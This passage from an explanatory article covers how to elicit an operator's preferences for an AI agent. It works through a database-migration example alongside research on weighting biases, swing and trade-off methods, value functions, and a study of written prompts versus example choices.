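| Warning, then "add any", with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81.4% |

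Simply asking people to check their lists had very little effect. The warning accounted for most of the improvement, and a high target helped further, even though students added fewer than five objectives on average when asked for nine. They rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so they were not padding their lists. Categories made no reliable difference once people had seen the warning.

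Giving people examples seems to have made them miss more objectives. In another experiment, some students saw four sample objectives before writing their own lists. They later ticked an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, which may have kept the students thinking about similar objectives. Memory researchers have also found that seeing some items from a set can make the rest harder to recall, much as query theory would predict. A settings page that says "for example, ask before deleting files" could similarly lead an operator to overlook other preferences. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list first, try to double it, and only then look at a ready-made one.

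### A ready-made list for agents

*PrefIx*, the test environment with simulated users, has a list of this kind with 14 attributes. Li and colleagues gave each attribute two or three settings, for a total of 31. Half of the attributes appear here.

| Attribute | Settings |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Ask before every action; ask once for a group of related actions; never ask |
| Tool transparency | Explain the choice of tool; mention it briefly; leave it out |
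| Collecting information | Ask for everything at once; ask step by step |
| Initiative | Act without waiting; wait for a go-ahead |
| Partial failure | Stop; carry on with the remaining subtasks |
| Switching tools after a failure | Switch automatically; ask first |
| Retrying after an error | Retry silently; report the error and ask |

The other seven cover the display of parameters and sources, the layout of answers, when the agent asks clarifying questions, whether it runs tasks in parallel, whether it tries several tools and how much it explains about errors.

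In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the users, who could not state their preferences openly. Some agents received a sample of earlier conversation and instructions to infer the user's preference from it, while others received only general instructions. The AI judges rated how well each agent's behavior matched the user's preference on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28 without the sample and 3.88 with it, a gain of 18.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most models improved most on transparency and less on initiative and on handling failures, so an operator may need to state their preferences on those two outright.

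The gains may not come entirely from inferring preferences, because the two groups of agents also had different prompts. Both groups were told to avoid unnecessary interruptions, but only the adaptive agents were warned of a penalty for explaining or asking more than necessary. The four models that Li and colleagues tested also acted as the judges. Most importantly for elicitation, each simulated user had only one preference, so the experiment could not show how people trade one attribute off against another.

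The list is a useful reminder of things an operator might forget, but it would not be enough for the database migration. It covers interruptions in detail but has no attribute for money spent, total time taken or the chance of an outage. Some of these concerns appear indirectly. Li and colleagues describe the user who wants to confirm every action as someone who prioritises safety, so a preference about confirmation may really be a preference about risk.

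### Attributes that stand in for others

A proxy attribute is an indirect measure of something a person wants. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) studied how people weigh proxy attributes when choosing between ways of controlling pollution. Each participant made two sets of judgments. In one set, the outcomes differed in cost and in how much illness the pollution caused. In the other, they differed in cost and in the level of emissions, a proxy for illness.

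If emissions matter only because they make people ill, the weight people give them should depend on the weight they give illness and on how much illness a given amount of emissions causes. Almost every participant gave emissions more weight than that. The bias was large enough to lead to substantially worse choices, by the participants' own standards, in a simulated policy decision. Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations and found strong support for one, that people relied on a general attitude about which goals matter more instead of working out how much extra cost they would accept for a given cut in emissions.

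The problem may be worse when the list includes only the proxy. *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes* (MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros, 2007) gives the example of car buyers who seem to care about airbags but want a car that protects them in a crash. Crash protection is hard to judge, so buyers express their desire for it through airbags. The researchers tested this idea with surveys about paper towels. In one, 70 people chose between towels without any information about absorbency, strength or softness. Another 73 people saw average ratings for all three on every towel, and 74 saw ratings that varied. The researchers expected quilting, which advertisers link to absorbency, to influence choices most when the survey gave no information about absorbency. They report that the results supported their account.

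If a form lists approval steps but not outage risk, an operator might ask for many approvals to prevent outages, even though an approval only prevents an outage if the operator notices what is wrong. Adding outage risk to the form could fix this, but the operator might then count the same concern under both attributes.

Bond and colleagues distinguish means objectives, which people value as a way to achieve something else, from fundamental objectives, which people value for their own sake. They suggest asking "Why is this objective important?" about each item on a list. If the operator wants approvals so that nothing breaks, outage risk already covers the concern. But if the operator wants a say in what happens to their own systems, whatever the risk, that is a separate objective and belongs on the list.

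### Splitting and grouping attributes

Splitting one attribute into two tends to increase its total weight, even though nothing about the options has changed. This effect is called splitting bias. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five sets of experiments, all of which found it. In some, it persisted even though participants were told to avoid it. At least six of the 14 attributes in *PrefIx* concern when the agent should stop to ask or wait. If an operator weighed these alongside a single attribute for outage risk, interruptions would probably get too much weight.

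Analysts often organise long lists of attributes into a hierarchy. People first weigh the headings against each other, then weigh the attributes under each heading, and each attribute's final weight is the product of the two. Experiments have found that people give an attribute more weight when it appears higher in the hierarchy. The number of attributes under each heading also affects the weights. Marttunen and colleagues give the example of one heading with two attributes and another with five, all equally important. The heading with five should get two and a half times the weight of the other, but people tend to give it less than that, so its attributes end up with too little weight. They call this asymmetry bias.

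They then looked for such effects in 61 real applications of decision analysis, mostly about water and energy, in 25 countries. Twenty-three cases with uneven groups provided 103 sets of weights. In 71% of these sets, the attributes in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In a narrower comparison, they found 20 sets in which the top attribute did not come from the group with the highest weight, and in 17 of those it came from the smallest group.

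These cases show the pattern outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. An analyst might put an especially important concern in a small group of its own, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. The experiments on splitting don't have this problem because the researchers controlled the lists.

Marttunen and colleagues recommend trying to simplify any list with more than 15 objectives. In the cases with longer lists, 71% of objectives had a weight of 0.05 or less, partly because the weights have to add up to 1. Minor objectives can still affect the decision when combined. In three cases, the five to eight least important objectives together weighed as much as the most important one.

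This advice seems to conflict with the finding that people's own lists of objectives are about half as long as they should be. People can reconcile the two by first listing as many objectives as they can, then removing proxies and duplicates before assigning weights.

### The same operator, three different winners

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposed that these effects all occur because people start by giving every attribute in a group equal weight and then adjust toward what they really think, but not far enough. They asked employees of an electric utility to weigh the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system, once with a flat list and once with a hierarchy. The results were consistent with this explanation, and they used their model to estimate what the weights would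 have been without the bias.

A simple version of the idea is

stated weight = a × own weight + (1 − a) × 1/n

where n is the number of attributes in the group and a is how far the person adjusts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Suppose the operator in the migration example adjusts halfway, so that a is 0.5. Their own weight for outage risk is 0.556, but with four attributes they start at 0.25 and stop at 0.403. Cost rises from 0.056 to 0.153. Fast, which was a distant last, now wins.

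Next, suppose the form splits outage risk into data loss and downtime, and each plan scores the same on both as it did on outage risk. The operator's own weight for outage risk is divided equally between the two. Each of the five attributes starts with a weight of 0.2, so the two parts of outage risk start with a combined weight of 0.4. They end with 0.478, and Checked wins.

Finally, suppose the form keeps the original four attributes but puts outage risk under one heading and time, interruptions and cost under another. The weight on outage risk starts at 0.5, because it has a heading to itself, and ends at 0.528. If the operator also adjusts halfway within the second group, Staged wins.

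| Weights used | Staged | Checked | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own weights | **0.667** | 0.639 | 0.444 |
| Halfway, four separate attributes | 0.542 | 0.578 | **0.597** |
| Halfway, outage risk split in two | 0.600 | **0.612** | 0.522 |
| Halfway, two headings | **0.639** | 0.634 | 0.472 |

The operator's values and the plans stayed the same throughout. Splitting outage risk happened to bring the result closer to those values, because the pull toward equal weights had reduced the weight on outage risk the most. Splitting cost into computing fees and software licenses would have moved the result further away, with Fast at 0.622, Checked at 0.591 and Staged at 0.500. A company that designs such a form could therefore favor a plan without asking any leading questions, and might do so by accident.

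Distorted weights do not always change a decision this much. In *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun (2026) found that a bias toward the existing option affected people's weights, but that using the structured method greatly reduced its effect on the final result. The migration is an especially close case. With four separate attributes, Staged wins only if the operator adjusts at least 78% of the way, and Fast wins if they adjust less than 54% of the way.

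### Whether people really drift toward equal weights

The halfway adjustment is an invented figure, and researchers disagree about how strong the pull toward equal weights is in practice. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists this pull, called the equalising bias, among the biases that can significantly distort an analysis and are hard to correct. Marttunen and colleagues looked for it in their real cases and did not find it. Across 96 sets of weights for two to four main objectives, the lowest weight in each set averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43, and the two were close to equal in only 5% of sets. They note that most of the evidence for the bias comes from people dividing money or probabilities, and suggest that it may be stronger when people have little interest in the decision, as students in an experiment might.

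This is good evidence that people with a stake in a decision rarely settle on equal weights, but much weaker evidence about whether they start there. The operator who adjusts halfway from four equal weights ends up with a lowest weight of 0.15 and a highest of 0.40, almost the same as the averages in the real cases, even though the operator's own weights run from 0.06 to 0.56. Detecting an incomplete adjustment requires knowing what people's weights would have been without it, which Marttunen and colleagues say they had no way to determine. Another of their results fits Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation. In about a third of the 103 sets from uneven hierarchies, the largest and smallest groups had roughly equal total weights, as they would if people had hardly moved from an even split between headings.

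The starting point may also depend on the method. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) compared two methods that start from different points, with university students weighing attributes for choosing a means of transport, and found different degrees of anchoring. So a form that begins with a different number could pull an operator toward something other than equal weights.

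Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object to much of the earlier evidence because it relies on averages across large groups. They show that such averages tend toward equal weights and do not describe how individuals behave. They also warn that weights based only on rank order can easily produce biases when the structure of the list changes. For example, a form might give four ranked attributes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so outage risk, ranked first, gets 40% of the total. If the form splits outage risk in two and the operator ranks the parts first and second out of five, the two parts together get 9 of the 15 points, or 60%, even without any psychological pull toward equal weights.

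Average weights can hide differences between operators. If one operator gives 80% of the weight to outages, another to time and a third to interruptions, and each gives 10% to each of the other two attributes, the average weight of each attribute is one third. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that each operator weighs the three attributes equally, although none of them does.

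## Measuring trade-offs with weights and value functions

An operator's weight of 80% on outages means little without the range of outage risk it applies to. If every available plan had an outage risk between 0.50% and 0.51%, even an operator who dreaded outages could reasonably ignore the difference and pick the quickest plan. If the risks ran from 0.5% to 50%, speed would hardly matter to that operator. An operator therefore can't give a definite answer to "How important is safety?" without knowing how much the plans differ in safety.

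In familiar cases, people usually see that a small gain on their most important goal may not make up for losses on others. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is salary, but who would not take a job that paid ten Finnish marks more and was otherwise worse. People start to go wrong when they turn "most important" into a number and put it into a formula.

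*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a car buyer who gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The buyer is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If each criterion is scored on a scale from the worst to the best of these three cars, the cheapest gets the highest possible score for price and the most expensive gets zero. The cheapest car wins easily, although its only advantage is a saving of at most $200. The buyer meant the 70% to reflect the importance of price in general, but the formula applied it to a $200 difference.

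### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids this mistake by asking about specific improvements. The operator imagines a migration with every attribute at its worst level: nine hours, $90, six interruptions and a 4% chance of an outage. They then choose the one attribute they would most like to move to its best level, and that move gets 100 points. Next they choose the second most valuable move and score it against the first, and so on. The 100, 40, 30 and 10 points used for the migration could come from these answers:

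| Improvement from worst to best | Points | Weight (points ÷ 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Outage risk from 4% to 0.5% | 100 | 0.556 |
| Time from 9 hours to 2 | 40 | 0.222 |
| Interruptions from 6 to none | 30 | 0.167 |
| Cost from $90 to $20 | 10 | 0.056 |

The 40 points mean that this operator values saving seven hours 40% as much as cutting the outage risk by 3.5 percentage points, not that time is 40% as important as safety.

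The points also imply exchange rates, which the operator can check. With linear value functions, a percentage point of outage risk is worth 100 / 3.5 = 28.6 points, an hour is worth 40 / 7 = 5.7 and a dollar is worth 10 / 70 = 0.14. So the operator should be willing to wait half an hour, or pay $20, to reduce the outage risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If either trade seems unreasonable to the operator, at least one of the scores is wrong.

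Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, says the most common mistake in eliciting weights is treating them as "direct importance". He used swing questions with food safety experts, who ranked imaginary food categories, each with one impact at its highest level and the others at their lowest.

Even the answers to good questions may go unused. In another of Montibeller's projects, British policy makers gave clearly different swing weights to four kinds of harm from animal diseases, with public health the highest. The finished tool weighted each kind of harm at 25%, because unequal weights would have been hard to justify politically.

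### The trade-off method

In the trade-off method, the operator gives no points at all. They compare two imaginary plans that differ in only two attributes. One plan takes two hours and has a 4% chance of an outage. The other takes nine hours, and the operator says how low its outage risk would have to be to make the plans equally good. Both plans cost $90 and involve six interruptions. If the operator answers 2.6%, the two plans have the same value, so

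w(time) × 1 = w(outage risk) × v(2.6%)

With a linear value function, 2.6% is 40% of the way from 4% to 0.5%, so time gets 0.4 times the weight of outage risk, as it did with the swing points. Answers of 2.95% for interruptions and 3.65% for cost would reproduce the other two weights. This calculation only works if the analyst knows the value function for outage risk, whereas swing points give weights directly.

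Which attribute people adjust can affect the result. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops when choosing an apartment. Each person compared their most important attribute with the other two, and their least important attribute with the other two. If people were consistent, both sets of comparisons would give the same weights.

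| Each person's own ranking | Comparisons with the most important | Comparisons with the least important | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle attribute | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important attribute | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring. People start from an attribute's worst level and adjust too little, which makes a small improvement seem worth more than it is. Scale compatibility would also make people give more weight to the attribute they answer in, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

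The combined column comes from the best-worst trade-off, which finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that this method reduces the bias. It is a sensible compromise, but it uses the same answers as the other two columns, so we would expect its weights to fall between theirs. That result doesn't show that the combined weights are closer to what people wanted.

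### When scores can be added

Adding up scores requires mutual preferential independence, which means that when two plans differ in some attributes and match in the rest, the operator's preference between them does not depend on the levels of the matching attributes. Weights and scores of this kind also require difference independence, which is essentially the value independence introduced with the additive rule.

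Sun and colleagues tested for this by changing the attribute both options shared. In the migration example, the operator said two hours with a 4% outage risk was as good as nine hours with a 2.6% risk when both plans had six interruptions. The analyst would ask whether the plans would still be equally good with no interruptions. Someone who has to stay at their desk to approve six steps might accept more risk to finish early than someone who can go home. In that case the additive rule doesn't fit, and the analyst could redefine the attributes or use a multiplicative formula instead.

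According to Pöyhönen, attributes often fail to meet the condition that the additive rule requires, and most analyses never check it. People use the rule anyway because it is simple and its weights are easy to interpret. For four attributes, asking the operator a few questions to check the condition would take only minutes.

### Even swaps

John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described even swaps in 1998 as a way to compare options without weights. The operator changes one attribute of a plan and makes up for it by changing another, so that the revised plan is exactly as good as the original. They continue until two plans differ on only one attribute, or until one plan is at least as good as the other on everything. Here the operator turns Staged into something they can compare directly with Checked:

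| Plan | Time | Cost | Interruptions | Outage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 9 hours | $90 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Save four hours, accept more risk | 5 hours | $90 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Save $45, accept more risk | 5 hours | $45 | 2 | 1.525% |
| Accept four more interruptions for less risk | 5 hours | $45 | 6 | 0.825% |
| Checked | 5 hours | $45 | 6 | 1% |

The revised version of Staged matches Checked on everything except outage risk, where it is better, so the operator should choose Staged. The two methods agree because the swaps in this table follow the exchange rates implied by the swing points. A real operator would judge each swap afresh and might well give different answers.

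In principle, even swaps require fewer assumptions than weights. The operator judges each swap with the whole plan in view, so they don't need a value function or an additive rule. But the judgments are hard, since few people know how much outage risk they would accept to save $45, and the order of the swaps can affect the result. Rezaei and colleagues mention remedies that another team proposed in 2020 for anchoring in even swaps, including changing the reference point during the process and adding an extra attribute as a measuring stick.

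### Midvalue splitting

So far, the example has assumed that every hour saved is worth the same. To test this assumption with midvalue splitting, the analyst asks for a time that divides the range from nine hours to two into two parts of equal value. Someone with a linear value function would answer 5.5 hours.

Suppose instead that the operator says seven hours, because a migration that long would fit in a working day. Going from nine hours to seven is then worth as much as going from seven to two, and seven hours scores 0.5. The operator splits each part the same way, at eight hours (0.25) and five hours (0.75). As a check, the analyst asks whether going from eight hours to seven is worth as much as going from seven to five. If not, the operator revises the first answer.

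Changing the shape of the value function for time, while keeping the weights the same, raises the time score of Checked, which takes five hours, from 0.571 to 0.75. Its overall value rises from 0.639 to 0.679, which puts it ahead of Staged at 0.667.

The outage column in the migration table raises a separate problem because it treats a 4% chance of an outage as a plain quantity, like hours. Montibeller explains that value functions describe preferences between outcomes that are certain, while utility functions also account for people's attitudes to risk. Practitioners often use value functions instead of utility functions, which seems reasonable for a minor outage but less so for one that could close the business.

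### The analyst's starting point

An analyst often begins midvalue splitting by suggesting a number and asking whether it is about halfway in value. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested whether this suggestion affects the answer. They asked 320 people in six European countries about apartments that differed in rent, from €700 to €1,500, and in commuting distance. People in the group given high suggested rents compared a drop from €1,500 to €1,340 with a drop from €1,340 to €700, made a similar comparison at €1,180, and then named their own midpoint.

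The researchers also tried two remedies. They gave one group no suggested number, and they gave two other groups both a low and a high number, in opposite orders.

| Suggested numbers | Rent midpoint, as a share of the range | Value of the test apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.59 |

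The last column shows that the bias carried over into the overall result. Earlier in the survey, participants had adjusted a test apartment until it was as good as two others, each with a value of 0.5, so their value functions should have given it 0.5 too. Instead, the value came out above 0.5 for 82% of the high group and 51% of the low group.

Sun and colleagues conclude that both remedies worked. All three remedy groups gave the test apartment significantly lower values than the high group. But every group's average was significantly above 0.5, and the group with low suggestions came closest. The remedies made the starting point matter less, but they didn't make people's value functions agree with their earlier choices. The effect was also weaker for commuting distance, where the average midpoint was 0.40 in the low group and 0.45 in the high group.

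A shift of this size would not change the winner in the migration example. Seven percent of the range from two to nine hours is about half an hour, and moving the midpoint from 5.5 to 6 hours would raise Checked to about 0.651, still behind Staged. Operators' ability to answer the questions may be a bigger practical concern. Of the 404 people who finished the survey, 84 gave values outside the range or the same value for all three midpoints, and Sun and colleagues excluded them. An operator who fills in a form alone could easily make the same errors.

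### When another option changes the range

Suppose a colleague suggests a fourth strategy, Legacy, which takes three hours, costs $20, requires no interruptions and has a 7.5% chance of an outage. Nobody should choose it, since Fast is quicker and safer, costs the same and also requires no interruptions. But adding Legacy doubles the range of outage risk, from 3.5 percentage points to 7. Moving from the worst risk to the best is now worth twice as much, so the points for that move should rise from 100 to 200.

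| Points for outage risk | Staged | Checked | Fast | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before adding Legacy | **0.667** | 0.639 | 0.444 | |
| 100, after adding Legacy | 0.667 | 0.679 | **0.722** | 0.413 |
| 200, after adding Legacy | **0.786** | 0.768 | 0.643 | 0.265 |

If the operator leaves the points at 100, an option that nobody wants completely reverses the order of the original three strategies. Raising the points to 200 restores the order. A smaller increase can be enough to return Staged to first place, since it wins above 130 points. Checked wins between about 118 and 130, and Fast wins below that.

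Experiments suggest that people rarely adjust their weights fully to an attribute's range. Gregory Fischer compared three methods of eliciting weights in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range, while swing and trade-off weights did, but by less than the theory requires. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the correct adjustment, Monat reports Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

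In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber also found that people adjust weights too little when attribute ranges change. Monat gives the average index in their study as 0.34. If we read the index loosely as the share of the required increase that people make, direct ratings would give outage risk 112 points and put Fast first, while swing weights would give it 162 points and keep Staged first. An index of 0.34 would also keep Staged first, but narrowly.

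Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of the range when the question makes them compare improvements in different attributes, which fits the ordering of his three methods. Alternatively, people may already have a typical range in mind and see no reason to change it. Monat cites experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron in which weights did not respond to the range in five cases out of six. The exception used artificial scales that people could not connect to anything they knew. If the second explanation is right, an engineer with firm ideas about normal outage risks may be especially slow to adjust their weights to the range.

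Monat's solution is for the operator to choose the ends of the scale from experience, such as outage risks of 0% and 10%, instead of using the best and worst available options. These ends would stay fixed whatever the options, so adding or removing Legacy would not change any scores or weights. Monat would pair these scales with ordinary importance ratings, arguing that swing weights would count the range twice.

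Fixing the scale is a good idea, but the objection to swing weights seems mistaken. A weight always has to match the range of its scale, and asking about a swing from 10% to 0% gives a weight that matches that range. At the operator's current rate of exchange, the answer should be 286 points. Importance ratings would give the right weight only if people happened to have the same range in mind, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than others. A wide scale can also make the differences between the available plans look too small to matter.

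### Why a ranking is not enough

An operator who struggles to give points can usually still put the attributes in order. Montibeller notes that rankings are easier to give and more stable than numbers. Several methods turn a ranking into weights, including rank-order centroid weights, which average all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With n attributes, the one ranked i-th gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

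With four attributes, the formula's weights are 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. If the operator ranks the four swings in the migration example as before, Checked scores 0.641 and Staged scores 0.618, whereas Staged scored higher with the swing points. The formula gives time more weight than the operator did (0.271 instead of 0.222), which favors Checked because it is four hours faster than Staged.

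Any of the three plans could be best under the same ranking. An operator whose points were 100, 95, 90 and 85 would rank the improvements in the same order, but Fast would have the highest score by a wide margin, at 0.730. Rank-order weights are a reasonable guess when only a ranking is available, but they can't decide between plans when the choice depends on how much more one improvement is worth than another.

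### Ratings, words and paired comparisons

Direct rating is the simplest numerical method. The operator gives each attribute any number that seems to reflect its importance, or divides 100 points among the attributes. This is quick, but Fischer's results suggest that people may not think about each attribute's range. Operators can also rate levels directly, for example by giving two hours 100, nine hours 0 and five hours something in between. This is easier than midvalue splitting, though Sun and colleagues warn that the order in which people rate the levels could anchor their ratings.

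In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people compare every pair of attributes and rate which is more important, and by how much, on a scale from 1 ("equally important") to 9 ("extremely more important"). A mathematical procedure then finds weights that fit the answers. Four attributes require six comparisons, which overlap enough to reveal contradictory answers. *Popular MCDA Methods* puts AHP first in its ranking of multi-criteria decision analysis methods, but it ranks them by how visible they are, not how accurate.

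AHP questions often leave out the ranges, which causes the same problem as in the car buyer example. The scale also stops at nine, so the operator in the migration example can't express that the swing in outage risk matters ten times as much as the swing in cost. Adding an option can also reverse the order of the others, much as adding Legacy did, because of how AHP rescales the scores.

In the Best-Worst Method, the operator compares the most important attribute with all the others, and all the others with the least important, which takes five comparisons for four attributes. The anchors at opposite ends are meant to partly cancel out. Rezaei and colleagues compared the method with Swing, which starts from 100 points for the most important attribute, and with SMART (the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique), which starts from 10 points for the least important. The Best-Worst Method gave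 more weight to important attributes and less to minor ones than either Swing or SMART.

They consider the more uneven weights an improvement because they believe that SMART and Swing both give minor attributes too much weight. Part of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which people estimated quantities with known correct values, but an operator's preferences have no known correct values to check against. More uneven weights are better only if the operator's own weights are that uneven.

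### How far the methods agree

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) tested whether these methods give the same answer, as they should if they all measure the same thing. The experiment was run online with 407 people, most of them students. Each person named three jobs they might want, chose two to five attributes, and then weighted the attributes using direct rating, SMART, Swing, trade-offs and a version of AHP, in random order.

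All five methods gave the same top job for 69% of people and the same complete ranking for 56%. Direct rating, Swing and trade-offs gave similar weights, while SMART and AHP gave more uneven ones. Rank-order centroid weights gave the same top job as each method except AHP for 76% to 78% of people. This agreement is fairly reassuring, but with only three jobs, two methods would often agree by chance. People also used all the methods in one sitting, so they may have reused numbers from one method in the next.

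In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1991), Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt had 200 people weigh attributes for choosing a nuclear waste site. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, weights from a method based on prices did not correlate with those from any of the other three methods. Participants also found it hard to make their trade-off answers consistent. People weighing the attributes of jobs had the same difficulty, and only the 36 who made every attribute equally important had perfectly consistent trade-offs.

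Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen traced much of the disagreement to the numbers people chose. With Swing, 62% used only multiples of ten. With AHP, some people used the usual scale, where "strongly more important" means a ratio of 5, and others used a scale where it means 2.33. People chose the phrase about equally often on both scales (22% and 18%), so they seem to have responded to the words and ignored the ratios. The average ratio between the top two attributes was nearly 4 on the usual scale and a little over 2 on the other.

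They suggest that people may use numbers only to rank the attributes. This would be a serious problem for the migration, since the operator's ranking fits all three plans. If 40 points for time just meant "second", the narrow win for Staged would mean very little.

They recommend using more than one method to expose such inconsistencies, and a single trade-off question could do this for the migration. The operator would be asked what outage risk makes nine hours as good as two hours with a 4% risk. If they gave time 40 points, their answer should be about 2.6%. If they answer 2%, time should have 57 points, and Checked scores highest.

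## Written instructions compared with example choices

An operator can describe their weights and trade-offs to the agent in words, which gives it a stated preference, or give it some choices they have already made, from which it can infer a revealed preference. Written instructions can in principle be as precise as the operator likes, whereas a few choices usually fit many different preferences. But it is much easier in practice to pick Staged over Checked than to explain why.

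### Predicting choices between lotteries

Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared written instructions with example choices in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. In early 2026 they had adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own 13 choices while writing it. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs. The analysis covers 267 people and excludes those who wrote nothing informative or pasted text into their prompts.

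For each person, the researchers set up two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only the person's first 13 choices, the other saw only the prompt, and both tried to predict the 13 new choices. People had a reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could come from a lottery that either agent picked for them.

| Information used for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
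|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard model of risk | 75% |

Choices led to about 0.4 more correct predictions per person out of 13 than prompts did, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference looks larger when compared with how much each improved on guessing while knowing nothing about the person. A prompt added six percentage points of accuracy, and the choices added nine.

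Just two choices from the harder pairs could match the average prompt. In the easy pairs, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, so most people probably chose the same way and revealed little about themselves.

The standard model in the last row scores each lottery by its expected utility, the sum of p × u(x) over the possible payments x, where p is the probability of each payment. Its utility function is usually written

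u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where r measures how strongly a person avoids risk. Someone with an r of zero cares only about the average payment. The model did about as well as the agent, so one number per person, with some allowance for random error, captures most of what the choices could teach. That probably explains why two of them went so far.

No question appeared twice in exactly the same form, so it is hard to know how much better any method could have done. If people would have answered some questions differently a second time, 74% may be close to the best possible result.

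### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Their best evidence is that when Claude wrote prompts from people's choices, using the same information and instructions the people had, its prompts did significantly better than the human ones and about as well as the choices themselves. So a written description can capture nearly everything useful in the 13 choices, but people did not write such a description even with those choices in front of them.

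Prompts written by people averaged 239 characters, and those written by Claude averaged 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the human prompts, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

The researchers also found that the gap between the two agents' accuracy was smaller when a person's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's. This evidence is much weaker, because similarity explained only 1.3% of the variation in the gap and the result was not significant at the usual 5% level.

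Having an AI system write the prompts doesn't always help, either. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts reached 71%, no better than the ones people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's prompts, so the weakness was in the prompts it wrote.

Difficulty putting preferences into words may not be the whole explanation. Some people may have stopped early, since the page let them continue after 60 seconds. Others may have described how they would like to choose rather than how they actually do. Someone could sincerely write "go for the best average" and then shy away from the riskier lottery. Claude saw only the choices, so its prompts could not include such an aspiration. The human prompt counts as a failure only if the later choice was what the person really wanted.

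### Who gains from showing

Example choices gave more accurate predictions than written prompts for 46% of people, prompts were more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Example choices helped most for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory in ways that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953.

One set of questions offered a choice between a sure prize M and an 80% chance of a larger prize H, and another between a 25% chance of M and a 20% chance of H. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If u(M) > 0.8 × u(H), where u is utility, then 0.25 × u(M) > 0.2 × u(H), so anyone who takes the sure prize should also take the 25% chance of M, but people often switch to the 20% chance of H.

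Each person could show up to four reversals like this. Each reversal lowered the prompt agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the choice agent's by 2.6. Among people with no reversals, the two agents were about equally accurate. The researchers suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which they can express through a choice without having to analyze them. The gap between the agents was also smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

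People were poor judges of which method suited them. Before seeing any results, each person decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their prompt. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than a coin flip. Some of these mistakes are surely noise, because a single prediction out of 13 was enough to make one agent more accurate than the other. Still, people who relied on their prompts expected the prompts to do better on average, but the prompts did worse.

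An agent may also have both written instructions and example choices, and they can conflict. In about a quarter of cases, the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries. Given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT in 49%. Ellis and Huang think this reflects how the companies train their models, though they did not test that explanation.

An operator who writes "check with me often" but has always chosen the plan with the fewest interruptions could get different behavior after switching models. The same could happen if an agent treats quick approvals as revealed preferences. It would help to write down whether instructions or past choices take priority.

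### One goal, many prompts

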